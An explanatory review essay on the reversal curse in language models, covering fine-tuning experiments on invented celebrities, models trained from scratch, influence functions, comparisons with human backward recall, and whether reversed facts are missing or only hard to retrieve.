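# One-Way Learning in Language Models: The Reversal Curse and Whether It Extends to Rules and Values

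## What does it mean to learn something in only one direction?

A language model that has learned "A is B" from its training text often cannot produce A when asked about B. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this failure of generalization and gave the usual example. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" (Mary Lee Pfeiffer) but not "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?"

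Most people have never heard of Mary Lee Pfeiffer, so it wouldn't be strange for a model to miss both questions. Missing only the second is strange because the same fact answers both, and the first answer shows that the model has that fact in some form. It can even produce her full name from a question that doesn't contain it. It is unclear whether people show the same asymmetry. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader predicted that people would do better on the second question, since an unfamiliar name is easier to recognize than to produce. Another expected people to fail as GPT-4 did, on the theory that they associate the information with the celebrity. Neither had tested their prediction. Berglund and colleagues note that people find it harder to recite a memorized sequence backwards, but they know of no human effect as stark as the one in models.

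*How to do your own test of the Reversal Curse*, a note from that discussion, explains that anyone trying such a pair needs to ask the second question in a separate conversation that doesn't mention the child's name. Otherwise the model can find the answer in the conversation. The Pfeiffer question has lost most of its value as a test. Zero to Mastery's *Exercise*, from an online course, notes that newer models probably get it right and hints that this has something to do with the study's release date. But Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and still found them worse at reverse questions than at direct ones.

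### Predicting the next token

An autoregressive model is a language model that predicts each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The probability it gives to a whole text $x^1 x^2 \dots x^L$ is the product of its next-token probabilities:

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x^i \mid x^1,\dots,x^{i-1})$$

Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains that this makes the training signal directional. For example, training on the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" raises the probability of "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" given "Tom Cruise". It does not directly raise the probability of "Tom Cruise" given "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", which the model would use to answer who her son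 is, because the model predicts the son's name in that sentence before it sees the mother's.

Language models are usually trained in stages. Pretraining uses an enormous body of text, and fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning is commonly used to turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions. In an example from RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a pretrained model might follow "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals, while the fine-tuned model replies that it is Paris.

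Researchers who study the reversal curse also use fine-tuning to teach models made-up facts. With real celebrities, nobody outside the company that trained the model knows how often the training text named the child before the parent, so a wrong answer could have several causes. Berglund and colleagues invented Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". She can't have appeared in any model's pretraining data, and the experimenter decides whether her name comes before or after her film in the fine-tuning text.

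### In context and in the weights

A model can draw on information in its context or in its weights. Information in context is in the prompt, where the model can refer to it while answering, and is gone when the conversation ends. Information in the weights is a trace that training left in the parameters, and the model can no longer refer to the original sentence. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) use the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" to set out the four cases this creates and the result they expect in each.

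| Question | Sentence in the prompt | Sentence seen only in training |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | right | right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | right | usually wrong |

Real models have surely seen Plato and Aristotle in both orders, so the sentence stands in for a fact that appeared in training in only one order. Three of the four cells are unsurprising, but together they make the fourth puzzling, because the model has stored the fact and can also reverse facts of this kind. To test the pattern, Lampinen and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial relations. The training data included the reversed forms of 19,800 relations and left out those of another 200. When the prompt contained no helpful sentence, accuracy on those 200 was close to zero.

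A large pretrained model behaves in much the same way. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of invented celebrity facts, supplied either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. With the whole set in the prompt, the model scored near the ceiling on reversed facts. After fine-tuning on the set, with nothing in the prompt, it scored near zero. A general inability to see that "A is B" implies "B is A" therefore can't explain the curse. Jeon and colleagues stress that success in the prompt doesn't cure it either, because the relevant sentence won't always be in the prompt when a question comes up. They say the same of letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers, which helps it work with a fact it has already retrieved but doesn't guarantee the retrieval.

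The reversal curse is a failure of out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from things learned in training that are absent from the prompt. Berglund and colleagues define it by where the premises are, while Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, requires that the reasoning steps be non-trivial and appear in neither the prompt nor the model's written output. In Evans's example, a model is asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If it replies "Camilo José Cela" without writing out any steps, it has presumably combined two separately stored facts internally. That models can do some reasoning of this kind makes the reversal failure more surprising, because reversing a fact takes only one fact. The failure may not be total. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested symmetry, the logical property behind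 reversal, along with reflexivity and transitivity, using simple relations such as equality that the model met only in training. Results were mostly better than chance but fell short of consistent reasoning. The study trained only the representations of newly added tokens, so its result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary fine-tuning.

### Writing down a fact and its reverse

"A is B" is a convenient but slightly misleading label. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) write a fact as a triple $(s, r, t)$ of source, relation and target, such as (Tom Cruise, has as mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer). A forward question gives $s$ and $r$ and asks for $t$, while a reverse question gives $t$ and asks for $s$.

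Asking the reverse question properly requires the inverse relation, $r^{-1}$, which states the same fact starting from the other entity. Here the inverse is "has as child", so the reversed triple is (Mary Lee Pfeiffer, has as child, Tom Cruise). Swapping the names but not the relation gives "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's mother is Tom Cruise", which is false, so a model is right not to infer it. Jeon and colleagues give this warning when they use the shorthand themselves. A test that swaps the names without checking that the new sentence follows may reward a model for making invalid reversals.

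Some reversed questions have more than one right answer. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in the formal set-up of *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* by defining the forward relation as one-to-one, so that each $b$ belongs to exactly one $a$. For example, if Alice's husband is Bob, then Bob's wife is Alice. But a mother may have several children, so a model asked for her child hasn't failed if it names a celebrity's sibling instead of the celebrity. Berglund and colleagues allowed for this by asking GPT-4 each such question ten times and counting a success if the celebrity came up at least once. For their invented people, they wrote descriptions meant to fit only one person.

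"Forward" and "reverse" refer to the order in which the training text presented a fact, so going from child to mother is not inherently forward. If the training text had mostly read "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise", then "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" would be the forward question. Calderon and colleagues, who take their facts from Wikipedia, treat whichever of the two entities comes first in the source text as the subject, and they count a question that asks for the subject as a reverse question.

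### Paraphrase, reversal and new inference

Suppose a model has learned that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". There are at least three ways to check whether the model generalizes from this fact, and they are easy to confuse.

An order-preserving paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the name ahead of the film, as in "Daphne Barrington, known far and wide for being the acclaimed director of" followed by the film. A reversed statement puts the film first: "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is called Daphne Barrington." Both count as paraphrases in ordinary speech, so an experimenter who reports that a model handles rewording well may have tested only rewordings that keep the original order. Berglund and colleagues wrote thirty paraphrases of each fact, all in the original order, so adding them gave the model more varied wording but no examples of the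 reverse direction.

A new inference requires more than a single fact. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues built a small world of nonsense words in which gruds (dogs) are abmes (mammals) and abmes are rony (warm-blooded), and tested whether the model would combine these two facts to conclude that gruds are rony. A model that fails could be missing either fact, or it could have both and be unable to combine them. A failed reversal has fewer possible causes. If the model answers order-preserving paraphrases correctly, it has learned the fact, so a wrong answer to the reverse question must come from the change of direction. Experiments on reversal therefore normally report scores for both kinds of question together.

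In rich data, it can be hard to tell a reversal from a new inference. In the nonsense world, unlike in the list of celebrities, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, more than chance would give. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that the model reached these answers indirectly. Suppose training includes "birds include eagles" and the test asks what eagles are. If other training sentences mention that eagles have wings, the association between wings and birds may be enough to produce the answer, even if the model never learned to use the original sentence in reverse. A correct reverse answer is therefore clearer evidence of reversal when the training data contains no related facts.

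### Two ways of keeping score

The simpler measure is exact-match accuracy. The experimenter runs the model at temperature zero, where it always picks its most probable next token, and counts how often the output is the expected answer. Small allowances are common. Jeon and colleagues, for example, ignore capitalization and stray spaces, and accept either parent where both would be right. The measure suits names better than descriptions, because a correct description can be worded in many ways and only one of them matches. Some studies of real-world knowledge loosen the rule further. Calderon and colleagues collect eight answers to each question and have another language model grade them.

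Exact match can hide partial learning. Imagine that a model, asked who directed "A Journey Through Time", gives the right name a probability of one in 5,000 and some other invented name one in 50,000. It will almost certainly print something else and score zero, although training has plainly left it with some link from film to director. The second measure is there to pick up such traces. It compares the probability of the right name $n$, given the description $d$, with the probability of a randomly chosen name $n_r$:

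$$P(n \mid d) \quad \text{against} \quad P(n_r \mid d)$$

The random name should come from the same fine-tuning set, because training on a list of invented people makes all their names more probable. The right name could therefore beat a name from outside the set even if the model had not linked it to the description. For each of thirty facts, Berglund and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of the right name and a random name over ten differently worded prompts. They detected no difference between the right names and the random ones. This is a much stronger result than a low exact-match score, because it means the description did not make the right name any more probable. With only thirty facts, however, the test could have missed a very small effect.

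Both measures test recall, in which the model must produce the answer unaided. Recognition, in which the model only has to pick the right answer from a list, is easier, and a model can score well on it but poorly on recall.

### Rules as links between two things

The same question arises for rules, because a rule also links a condition and an action, and training usually presents them in one order. When developers fine-tune a model on example conversations, they typically apply the loss only to the replies, as RLHF Book explains, so the model learns to predict the action from the condition, never the condition from the action. Berglund and colleagues tested one rule-like case by fine-tuning models on instructions of the form "Answer with X when you see Y", but the models did not answer with X when given Y.

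## What did the first reversal experiments find?

In August and September 2023, three groups published evidence of the reversal curse. One fine-tuned existing models on invented facts, another trained models from scratch, and the third estimated which training texts influenced a model's answers.

### Invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up pairs of names and descriptions, such as Uriah Hawthorne, composer of "Abyssal Melodies", and divided them at random into three sets of thirty. The training text put the name first in one set and the description first in another. The third set gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents. With thirty paraphrases of each fact in each order, this came to 3,600 short documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and then tested it with ten new prompts per fact.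 The largest model produced these exact-match scores, in percent:

| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The score of 50.0 is low partly because the model has to reproduce a whole description word for word. The zeros are below chance, since guessing among the thirty names in a set would score about 3.3%. Berglund and colleagues compare the result to a model that answers with random names from the description-first set. Training had taught the model to produce those names after a description, but they are all wrong for facts from the name-first set.

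Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the right name with that of a random one in twelve runs, three for each model size. No run showed a significant difference, and in eleven of the twelve the right name was on average slightly less probable than the random one. This pattern is weak evidence because all the runs used the same thirty facts, but a weak reverse link would tend to make the right name more probable.

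To check whether odd names or awkward questions made the task too hard for any model, Berglund and colleagues put the original sentence in GPT-3's prompt, along with three worked examples, and asked it to reverse the sentence. Every model size scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one direction, or one miss in thirty.

Berglund and colleagues describe the curse as a failure of logical deduction but concede that this is too simple. A language model learns to predict what people write, so it might have worked out that B is A and still not write it. Their second description avoids this objection. People often state a fact in both orders, so a good predictor of human text that has seen "A is B" should treat "B is A" as more likely, but the fine-tuned models showed no sign of doing so.

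### What they tried without success

It is hard to prove that a model can't do something, because a different training set-up might have worked. Changing the model size, the learning rate or the batch size (how many examples the model trains on at once) made no difference. Llama-1, a family of models from Meta, failed in the same way as GPT-3. In earlier work by the same group, paraphrases had helped models generalize from stated facts, but here they helped only in the trained direction.

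Berglund and colleagues used the third set of celebrities to try a remedy. They showed the model thirty facts in both orders, hoping it would learn from them to reverse the others, but it didn't. Thirty examples are few, but the small models that Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues later trained on 19,800 reversed relations didn't learn to reverse other relations either.

A further experiment used more data, with 100 facts per set and 100 paraphrases of each, for 40,000 documents in all. In the description-first set, the model then answered 99.9% of forward questions correctly but 0.0% of reversed ones. This was a single run of the smallest GPT-3 model, so it is weak evidence of what more data would do for a large model.

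The last variation used prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and instead trains a short run of numbers placed before the prompt. Berglund and colleagues used it to teach a Llama-1 model one fact, that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", in thirty wordings that all put the name first. The model then predicted her name no better from the correct description than from an unrelated one. A test of one fact is weak evidence, but the result fits the others, as does the result of a version of the experiment that used instructions instead of facts.

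### Celebrities and their parents

Fine-tuning on a few dozen invented people differs greatly from how a model learns about real ones, so Berglund and colleagues also tested what GPT-4 had learned in its ordinary training. They took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. They then gave it each parent's name and asked for a child. It named the celebrity at least once in ten tries for 33% of the pairs. They also report a figure of 28%, which seems to be the average over the tries.

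GPT-4 named 79% of all the parents correctly, while the 33% for naming the child covers only the 1,573 pairs where it had already named the parent correctly. Its forward score on those pairs is therefore 100%, which makes the gap wider than it first appears. But part of the gap comes from how the pairs were chosen, because any model will tend to do worse on a second question if the experimenter keeps only the cases where it got the first one right. The Llama-1 models provide a check, since their answers weren't used to choose the pairs, and they were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

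The Llama-1 models also help address a second worry, that GPT-4 could have named Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son but declined to. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid giving out information about private individuals. The prompt may have added to the problem, because it told the model to answer "I don't know" where appropriate and illustrated this with a question about a little-known woman. The versions of Llama-1 in this test had only been pretrained, so they had no additional training to withhold personal information.

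In a post presenting the paper, Berglund, Tong and colleagues note that GPT-4 sometimes answers the Pfeiffer question correctly when the prompt is worded differently. They expected it to fail more reliably on less famous celebrities whose surname differs from their parent's, such as the actor Gabriel Macht.

The celebrity test is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts, mainly because outsiders don't know what was in GPT-4's training data. Berglund and colleagues suspect that the data rarely named the parent before the celebrity, which would explain the gap. But Mary Lee Pfeiffer also appears far less often on the web than Tom Cruise, and a model might be worse at questions that start from an obscure name. The researchers call their conclusions from this test tentative, which seems right.

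### Models trained from scratch

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided the problem of unknown training text by training new models entirely on text they generated, biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gives the person's name first, followed by their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. In the reverse questions, which they call inverse search, the model gets some of these details and must give the name. Some questions have no unique answer, because two people can share a birth date. In the easiest one, the model gets all six details and must give only the first name.

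Allen-Zhu and Li trained the models on reverse questions and answers about half of the people, then tested them on the other half. The models therefore practised this kind of question on as many as 50,000 people, whereas Berglund and colleagues had given thirty facts as a hint. Accuracy on the other half was still close to zero, even on the easiest question. Whether the practice came after the biographies or alongside them made no difference. Raising the number of people to five million and using models about five times as large did not help either.

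The models had learned the biographies. When the training data contained five versions of each one, with different wording and shuffled sentences, they correctly answered more than 96% of forward questions about people whose questions were not in the training data. Only moving the name later in the biography, so that some of the details came before it, produced correct names in reverse, and Allen-Zhu and Li point out that the question is then no longer a reverse question.

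They conclude that language models can't do inverse search at all unless the training data contains the reverse order. One family of artificial biographies is narrow evidence for such a broad claim, but later controlled work supports it. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failure to the order of the training text and rules out a poor grasp of inverse relations as the cause. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that a model answers reverse questions only if it was trained to predict the source entity.

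Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. They offer this only as an illustration, since they couldn't control GPT-4's training data either. With the Bible, however, GPT-4 could often supply the preceding verse by writing down the number of the verse it was given, subtracting one, and reciting the verse with the new number. Allen-Zhu and Li don't count this as reversal, because each look-up runs forward and only the subtraction goes backwards.

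### Which training texts lie behind an answer

Both of these groups trained a model and looked at its answers. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) instead started from an answer and asked which training texts made it more probable. They used models of up to 52 billion parameters from the AI company Anthropic.

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one more copy of some text went into its training data. The direct way to find out would be to train the model again with the extra copy, which is far too expensive to do for thousands of texts. The influence function approximates the result without any retraining. For a training text $z$ and some measurable quantity $f$, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, it is

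$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$ for its loss on the text, which is high when the model predicts the text badly. It is easiest to read from the right. The last factor, together with the minus sign, gives the direction in which training on $z$ would push the parameters. The matrix $H$ records how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves in each direction, and multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push wherever the rest of the data holds the parameters firmly in place. The first factor then converts the resulting shift into a change in $f$. A high score means that another copy of $z$ would make the answer more probable, and a score near zero means that it would make hardly any difference.

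Grosse and colleagues noticed the effect of word order while looking at the prompt "The first President of the United States was", with "George Washington" as the answer. The texts with the highest influence scores consistently mentioned the presidency first and Washington afterwards. To test this, they invented Zorald Pfaff, first president of the Republic of Astrobia, wrote many versions of the sentence about him, and scored each for its influence on the corresponding prompt. Rewordings kept a high score as long as Pfaff's name came after the rest. When his name came first, the score fell sharply but not to zero.

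The remaining influence came from the name itself, not from a weak reverse link between the name and the presidency. When the researchers kept the name first and deleted everything about the presidency, the influence score stayed the same, so the sentence was only making "Zorald Pfaff" more probable as a string of letters. A second invented fact, about a substance named gleem, gave the same pattern.

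The effect extends to translation. For a prompt that asks for an English passage in Mandarin, the most influential texts were mostly English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the two languages cut the influence scores by at least a factor of ten. In their printed example, the score fell by less, from 0.116 to 0.030, but Mandarin text with no English scored 0.020, so the swapped English added very little.

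This is evidence about pretraining, which the fine-tuning experiments could not provide. But an influence function describes only the effect of a small change to a finished model. Grosse and colleagues say their results leave open the possibility that a model could learn to connect the two orders over a full course of training, through changes too large for the approximation to capture. They also examined only some of the parameters in each layer. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment has neither limitation, since their models went through all of training and still failed to connect the two orders. But those models were small and were trained only on artificial biographies and questions about them, limitations the influence-function study does not share.

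### Backward recall in people

People also struggle to recall information in reverse, but Berglund and colleagues consider the reversal curse more stark because people only become slower or less accurate, while their fine-tuned models showed no ability to recall in reverse.

Psychological research supports them, with some complications. *Differences in Verbal and Visuospatial Forward and Backward Order Recall* (Donolato, Giofrè and Mammarella, 2017), a review of 54 studies, found that people usually do worse when they repeat a list of digits in reverse. Most people do about equally well in both directions when they recall a sequence of positions in space, such as blocks that the experimenter taps one after another. Even for words and digits, *How do we perform backward serial recall?* (Norris, Hall and Gathercole, 2019) lists several studies with no overall difference in accuracy and a couple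 in which people did better backwards. In the paper's own experiment with spoken digits, people took about 0.49 seconds per digit forwards and 0.83 seconds backwards.

An old theory holds that people recall a list backwards by running through it forwards again and again, stopping one item earlier each time. Backward recall would then consist of repeated forward recall, much like GPT-4's method with Bible verses. Norris and colleagues found signs of this strategy in the timing of only two of their 24 participants. Most participants reported using a mixture of methods.

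These studies are probably not the right comparison, though. Someone who repeats a list of digits heard a few seconds ago is in roughly the position of a model with the sentence in its prompt, and models do well in that case. A list of digits also isn't a fact that links two things. A closer comparison is experiments on associative symmetry, which test whether someone who has learned to go from A to B will also go from B to A.

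People generally learn associations in both directions, but a 2022 review found that nearly all of the human studies had either trained the reverse pairing by accident or shown both items at once. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, designed a task to avoid both problems. Participants saw a picture and chose which of two others went with it, learning the pairs from feedback over 480 trials. If picture A went with B, then B went with a different picture. On some trials, B appeared with A as the wrong option, so anyone who had learned the reverse link would tend to choose incorrectly. With a one-second gap between the first picture and the two options, people were right on 58% of these trials and 75% of the others. They had evidently learned the reverse link, even though it lowered their scores. Pigeons in an earlier version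 of the task showed no such difference.

Berglund and colleagues mention that primates often fail at reversals too. *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons* found that baboons partly succeed. After learning pairs in one direction, they took about a third less time to learn the same pairs in reverse, and about three quarters more time when the new pairs contradicted the old ones.

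All of these tasks test recognition rather than recall, because they include the right answer. But comparing the probabilities a model gives to the right name and a random one is much like offering it two options, and the fine-tuned models did no better than chance on that test.

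## Is the reverse fact missing, or stored but hard to recall?

A model that can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son may have no stored link from her name to his, or it may have the link but fail to use it. If the link is missing, only different training will supply it, but a model that already has the link might recall it with a better prompt or more reasoning before it answers.

The early experiments suggest that the reverse fact is missing, while most work on recent models attributes the reversal curse to poor recall. But the early experiments used invented facts that appeared in only one order, and the recent ones mostly use real facts that may have appeared in any order in the training data.

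### Facts that recent models have but can't produce

Calderon and colleagues designed a test to distinguish these two possibilities. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. One article describes how three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The new band's name appears before Paterson's in the text, so the direct question asks for the bassist and the reverse question asks for the band.

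To find out whether a model has encoded a fact, they give it the article up to the point where "Bobby Paterson" should appear and ask it to continue. Chat models don't always continue a text in the expected way, so a second version ends the same passage with a direct question. To count as knowing the fact, the model must then answer four questions without the passage. Two are direct and two are reverse, and each pair has one wording close to the article and one more conversational. The model answers every question eight times, which gives the question a grade:

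$$g(q)=\frac{c_q}{c_q+i_q}$$

Here $c_q$ and $i_q$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers, leaving out any that are too vague to judge. If $E_f$ contains the two encoding tasks for a fact $f$ and $Q_f$ the four questions, then

$$\text{encoded: } \exists q\in E_f,\ g(q)>0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall q\in Q_f,\ g(q)>0.5$$

The standard for storage is deliberately lower than the standard for knowledge. One success with a lot of help is enough to show that the model has stored something, but to count as knowing a fact, the model has to recall it when the question's wording and direction change.

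The thirteen models ranged from Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each answered with and without thinking (written reasoning before the answer), except on the encoding tasks. Those never allowed thinking, because a model might use it to work out a fact it hadn't stored. GPT-5 had encoded 95.3% of the facts but could recall only 61.6% without thinking. Increasing model size improved storage more than recall. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of facts encoded rose from 14% to 76%, and the share that the model had encoded but couldn't recall even with thinking rose from 13% to 32%.

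GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions about facts it had encoded. Of the thirteen models, all but Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions. So the curse persists in these models, but the gap is moderate, whereas reverse scores in the fine-tuning experiments were near zero.

Wording doesn't seem to cause the gap. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing the close wording with the conversational one, and none showed a significant difference. They corrected strictly for the number of tests, so they could have missed small effects. The comparison also kept the direction fixed, so it tested only paraphrases that preserve the order.

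Two further results led Calderon and colleagues to call the curse a recall failure. When the questions became multiple choice, nine models scored higher on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four scored about the same on both. Thinking also helped most where recall was worst. It raised GPT-5's score by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, narrowing the gap from 9 points to 2. Calderon and colleagues argue that if the models had no link from the bassist to the band, they should have struggled in every format.

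A fact that counts as "encoded" may still be stored in only one direction, because both encoding tasks give the model text about the band and ask for the bassist. A model with a link from band to bassist but none from bassist to band would pass them and then fail the reverse question, just as a model with a recall problem would. Calderon and colleagues checked a related worry, that looking only at encoded facts favours direct questions, and found the same pattern without that restriction. This doesn't show that the reverse link exists, so the evidence for it has to come from the multiple-choice and thinking results.

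### What a multiple-choice answer proves

The recall reading goes back to Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, who fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities from the original experiments. They then asked both open questions and multiple-choice questions with four options. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters gave typical results, in percent:

| Order in training | Question gives | Open question | Multiple choice |
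|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 95.6 | 66.8 |
| Name first | Description | 2.2 | 70.3 |
| Description first | Description | 91.0 | 27.8 |
| Description first | Name | 5.7 | 25.5 |

Guessing would score 25% on multiple choice. The open-question scores measure how many words of the right answer appear in the reply, so a model may score 2.2 or 5.7 without answering any question correctly.

After name-first training, the model could almost never produce a name from a description, but it picked the right name from a list 70% of the time. Lin and colleagues take this as a counterexample to the claim that models can't grasp the equivalence of "A is B" and "B is A", and they attribute the model's failure to produce names to poor backward recall. Oddly, after description-first training, the model could answer "Who composed 'Abyssal Melodies'?" without being given options, yet it did little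 better than chance when it had to pick the right name from four.

To see why, they asked the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. The models wrote a fact with a person's name as its subject 70% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the question. For example, the training text said that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is called Uriah Hawthorne, but Llama 2 wrote that Xavier Pendleton, another of the options, composed it, and then chose Pendleton. Unmodified chat models also tended to write facts with names as subjects when the questions were about real celebrities. In the middle and later layers of the network, names in the prompt also influenced the choice more than descriptions did.

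So success depended on whether the name had been the subject of the training sentence. A model that starts from a name can use name-first facts, because it learned to go from the name to the description, but it would have to go backwards to use description-first facts. Training for 20 passes through the data instead of three didn't change this.

This explanation of the bias weakens the argument for a stored reverse link. Given a description and four names, the model can work forward from each name to find the one that leads to the description, so it never has to go from the description to the name. Similarly, in the Love and Money question, where the other options were Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue, a model that knows each band's members can check the bands one at a time in the direction it learned. We would therefore expect equal scores on direct and reverse multiple-choice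 questions even if the model stored every link in only one direction.

The chance-level multiple-choice scores don't prove that the reverse link is missing, either. After description-first training, the models also failed multiple-choice versions of questions they could answer without options, so a model may have the link and still fail to choose the right answer. Multiple choice is a poor way to tell whether the link is missing or just hard to recall, because it shows the model both parts of the fact.

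### What thinking adds

Most questions about a single fact need no chain of deductions, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help with them. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so the stored knowledge was the same in both conditions. They used two sets of 1,000 questions, mostly about single facts, and sampled up to 100 answers to each. Reasoning increased the share of questions that a model got right at least once, in some cases nearly doubling it. Questions labelled as complex didn't benefit more than simple ones.

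Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On the harder question set, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the additional tokens helped even though they had no useful content. Past about 2,000 tokens, more filler made results worse, and no amount matched real reasoning.

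The rest of the gain from reasoning came largely from recalling related facts. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and got the answer. Gekhman and colleagues then removed the answer from such lists and supplied the remaining facts as context with reasoning switched off, which recovered most of the gain across the two question sets. Recalling wrong facts made a right answer less likely. On the harder set, 41.4% of reasoning texts with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one error. Some of that difference arises because the model makes more errors on hard questions, but a smaller difference remained when they compared attempts at the same question.

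Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models don't, by default, make full use of reasoning to recall facts. Telling them to think step by step improved their recall of facts but not their performance in mathematics. Rewarding a model for correct trivia answers raised its score on that trivia set by 9.9% and on four other question sets by between 0.6% and 4.2%. Together, these results are good evidence that models store many facts they don't produce when asked directly.

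The two studies are weaker evidence about reversed facts, which neither examined separately. Gekhman and colleagues observed that reasoning texts often list candidate answers. A model looking for Bobby Paterson's band could list Scottish bands of the 1980s and recall the bassist of each, turning an open question into a multiple-choice one. In Calderon and colleagues' data, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the better reasoning models had encoded but didn't know, and at most 20% of those they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues interpret this as help with recall, and they are probably right. But an encoded fact is one with a working forward link, which a model also needs to check candidates. The filler result shows that extra computation can help without any written list, but not whether that hidden computation runs forwards or backwards.

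### Learning a way of asking

A model can score zero on a question and still have the answer stored. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* by separating in time the learning of facts and the learning of how to retrieve them. They fine-tuned two copies of Pythia, a small open model with 410 million parameters, on the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. They trained one copy only on statements such as "The capital of A is B." They trained the other on the same facts as statements and in four more forms, including a question and a line of dialogue. They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

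When the prompt was the beginning of a statement, both copies produced more than 99% of the new capitals they were tested on. Jang and colleagues then tried a list entry, "- Capital of X:", which neither copy had seen in training. The copy trained only on statements scored 0.0%, and the copy with practice in several forms scored 97.7%. The first copy still scored 0.0% after four times as much training on the new facts. Practice with false capitals or with currencies also helped, so the practice taught a way of responding to the prompt, not information about the answers. It helped much less on a prompt that shared no pair of adjacent tokens with the practised forms, such as "X's capital is", where the score rose only from 4% to 17%.

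To show that the model had stored the missing answers, the researchers swapped its hidden states just before the answer. A hidden state is the set of numbers from which the network computes its next token. Replacing the state produced by the list prompt with the one produced by the statement prompt raised accuracy on list prompts from 0% to 96.3%. The opposite swap reduced accuracy on statements from 99.7% to 2.3%. A state taken from a question about a different country worked almost as well as one from the same country, so the swap was not simply carrying the answer across.

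Two differences may explain why form had an effect here but not in the study by Calderon and colleagues. GPT-5 and competing models have been trained extensively to answer questions, so they resemble the copy trained on several forms. A conversational question also differs less from a formal one than a statement does from a list entry.

The recall reading would be easy to defend if reverse questions failed only because their form was unfamiliar, but Jang and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this. Every prompt in it goes from country to capital, and they didn't try their swap on a reversed fact. Earlier experiments come close to testing the idea. Allen-Zhu and Li's models and those of Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues had plenty of practice at reversing other facts, which should have taught them the form, yet they still scored near zero. Practice on other facts almost completely solved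 the problem of unfamiliar form but didn't help with direction. This is a good reason to think that the two problems are different, and that a fact learned in one order leaves little for a reverse question to retrieve.

### The name that became no more probable

When Berglund and colleagues gave models descriptions from invented facts, they detected no rise in the probability of the right name. One would expect at least a small rise, even when the model produced another name, if the failure were like having a word on the tip of one's tongue, which is how Calderon and colleagues describe recall failures.

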